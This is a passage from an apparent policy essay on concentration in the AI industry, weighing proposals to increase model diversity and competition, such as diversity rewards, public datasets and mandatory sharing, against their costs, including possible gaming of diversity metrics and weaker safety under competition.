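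The industry today looks most like this fourth outcome, except that several companies share the lead. They restrict the use of their models' outputs, and all of them can learn from open-weight models. This arrangement can persist even if variety is valuable, because the companies whose outputs would most help train rivals' models have the least reason to share them.

### Proposals that rest on variety

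Based on their experiments with groups of models, Hodel and West call for more models that serve particular domains and communities, and suggest requiring developers to state which tasks, languages and values a system is for. They also suggest that governments could reward outputs that make shared online data more diverse, or regulate how critical resources such as training data are distributed. Under their proposals, developers would monitor how much their models disagree with other models, in addition to their benchmark scores.

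Hodel and West's results show one drawback of using many models, since the group of sixteen did worst at first. They report that this early disadvantage can disappear if the group combines different families of models, if additional data makes the models different, or if each community's model is tested on something designed for that community. However, additional data isn't free, and a test designed for one community can't show whether the model would help anyone outside it.

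A reward for diversity would also be easy to exploit. A model that wrote random text would disagree with every other model, and one that made unusual mistakes would look more diverse than one that was usually right. To prevent this, the reward would have to go only to outputs that were different and correct. Such a reward would be hardest to design for tasks without a verifier, where variety among models might help most.

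Specialised models would not necessarily come from many companies. One developer could sell a legal model, a medical model and a model for each of 50 languages, all built on the same base. Requiring models to serve specific purposes could therefore increase the number of products without reducing concentration or removing the mistakes in their shared base.

Other proposals aim to help more developers compete. Korinek and Vipra suggest public datasets, mandatory data sharing in some cases and more disclosure of research. They also want outsiders to have quick access to leading companies' most capable tools, which would directly weaken the advantage of learning from an unreleased model. But forcing companies to share user data can conflict with privacy law, and developers may invest less if rivals can use the results almost immediately.

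Sharing data may also make developers' models more alike, as training on the same books did in the experiments by Vu and colleagues. A public dataset could therefore let more developers compete while reducing how much variety each one adds. Giving developers different data would preserve more variety, but someone would have to decide which data each developer got.

The largest drawback of having more developers could be reduced safety. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may encourage developers to neglect safety research to get ahead, and that openly releasing a sufficiently dangerous model would no longer be acceptable. If AI becomes that dangerous, they argue, society will have to give up some of the benefits of competition. Policies that spread the most capable models among more companies would then increase the risk, even if those models produced good training data for each other.

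Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing about market power in AI, at least for now. They particularly oppose regulating a leading developer like a utility, because regulators would have to decide in advance what a good model looks like when even experts can't predict which approach will work. They also doubt that government-funded competitors would add much to an industry that already attracts enormous private investment.

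Private investors pay for models they expect to make money, and have little reason to fund variety that would mainly help other developers' student models. A government that wanted variety could fund unusual training methods or new data instead of another general-purpose chatbot. Most of those projects would probably fail, and a leading developer could copy any that succeeded.
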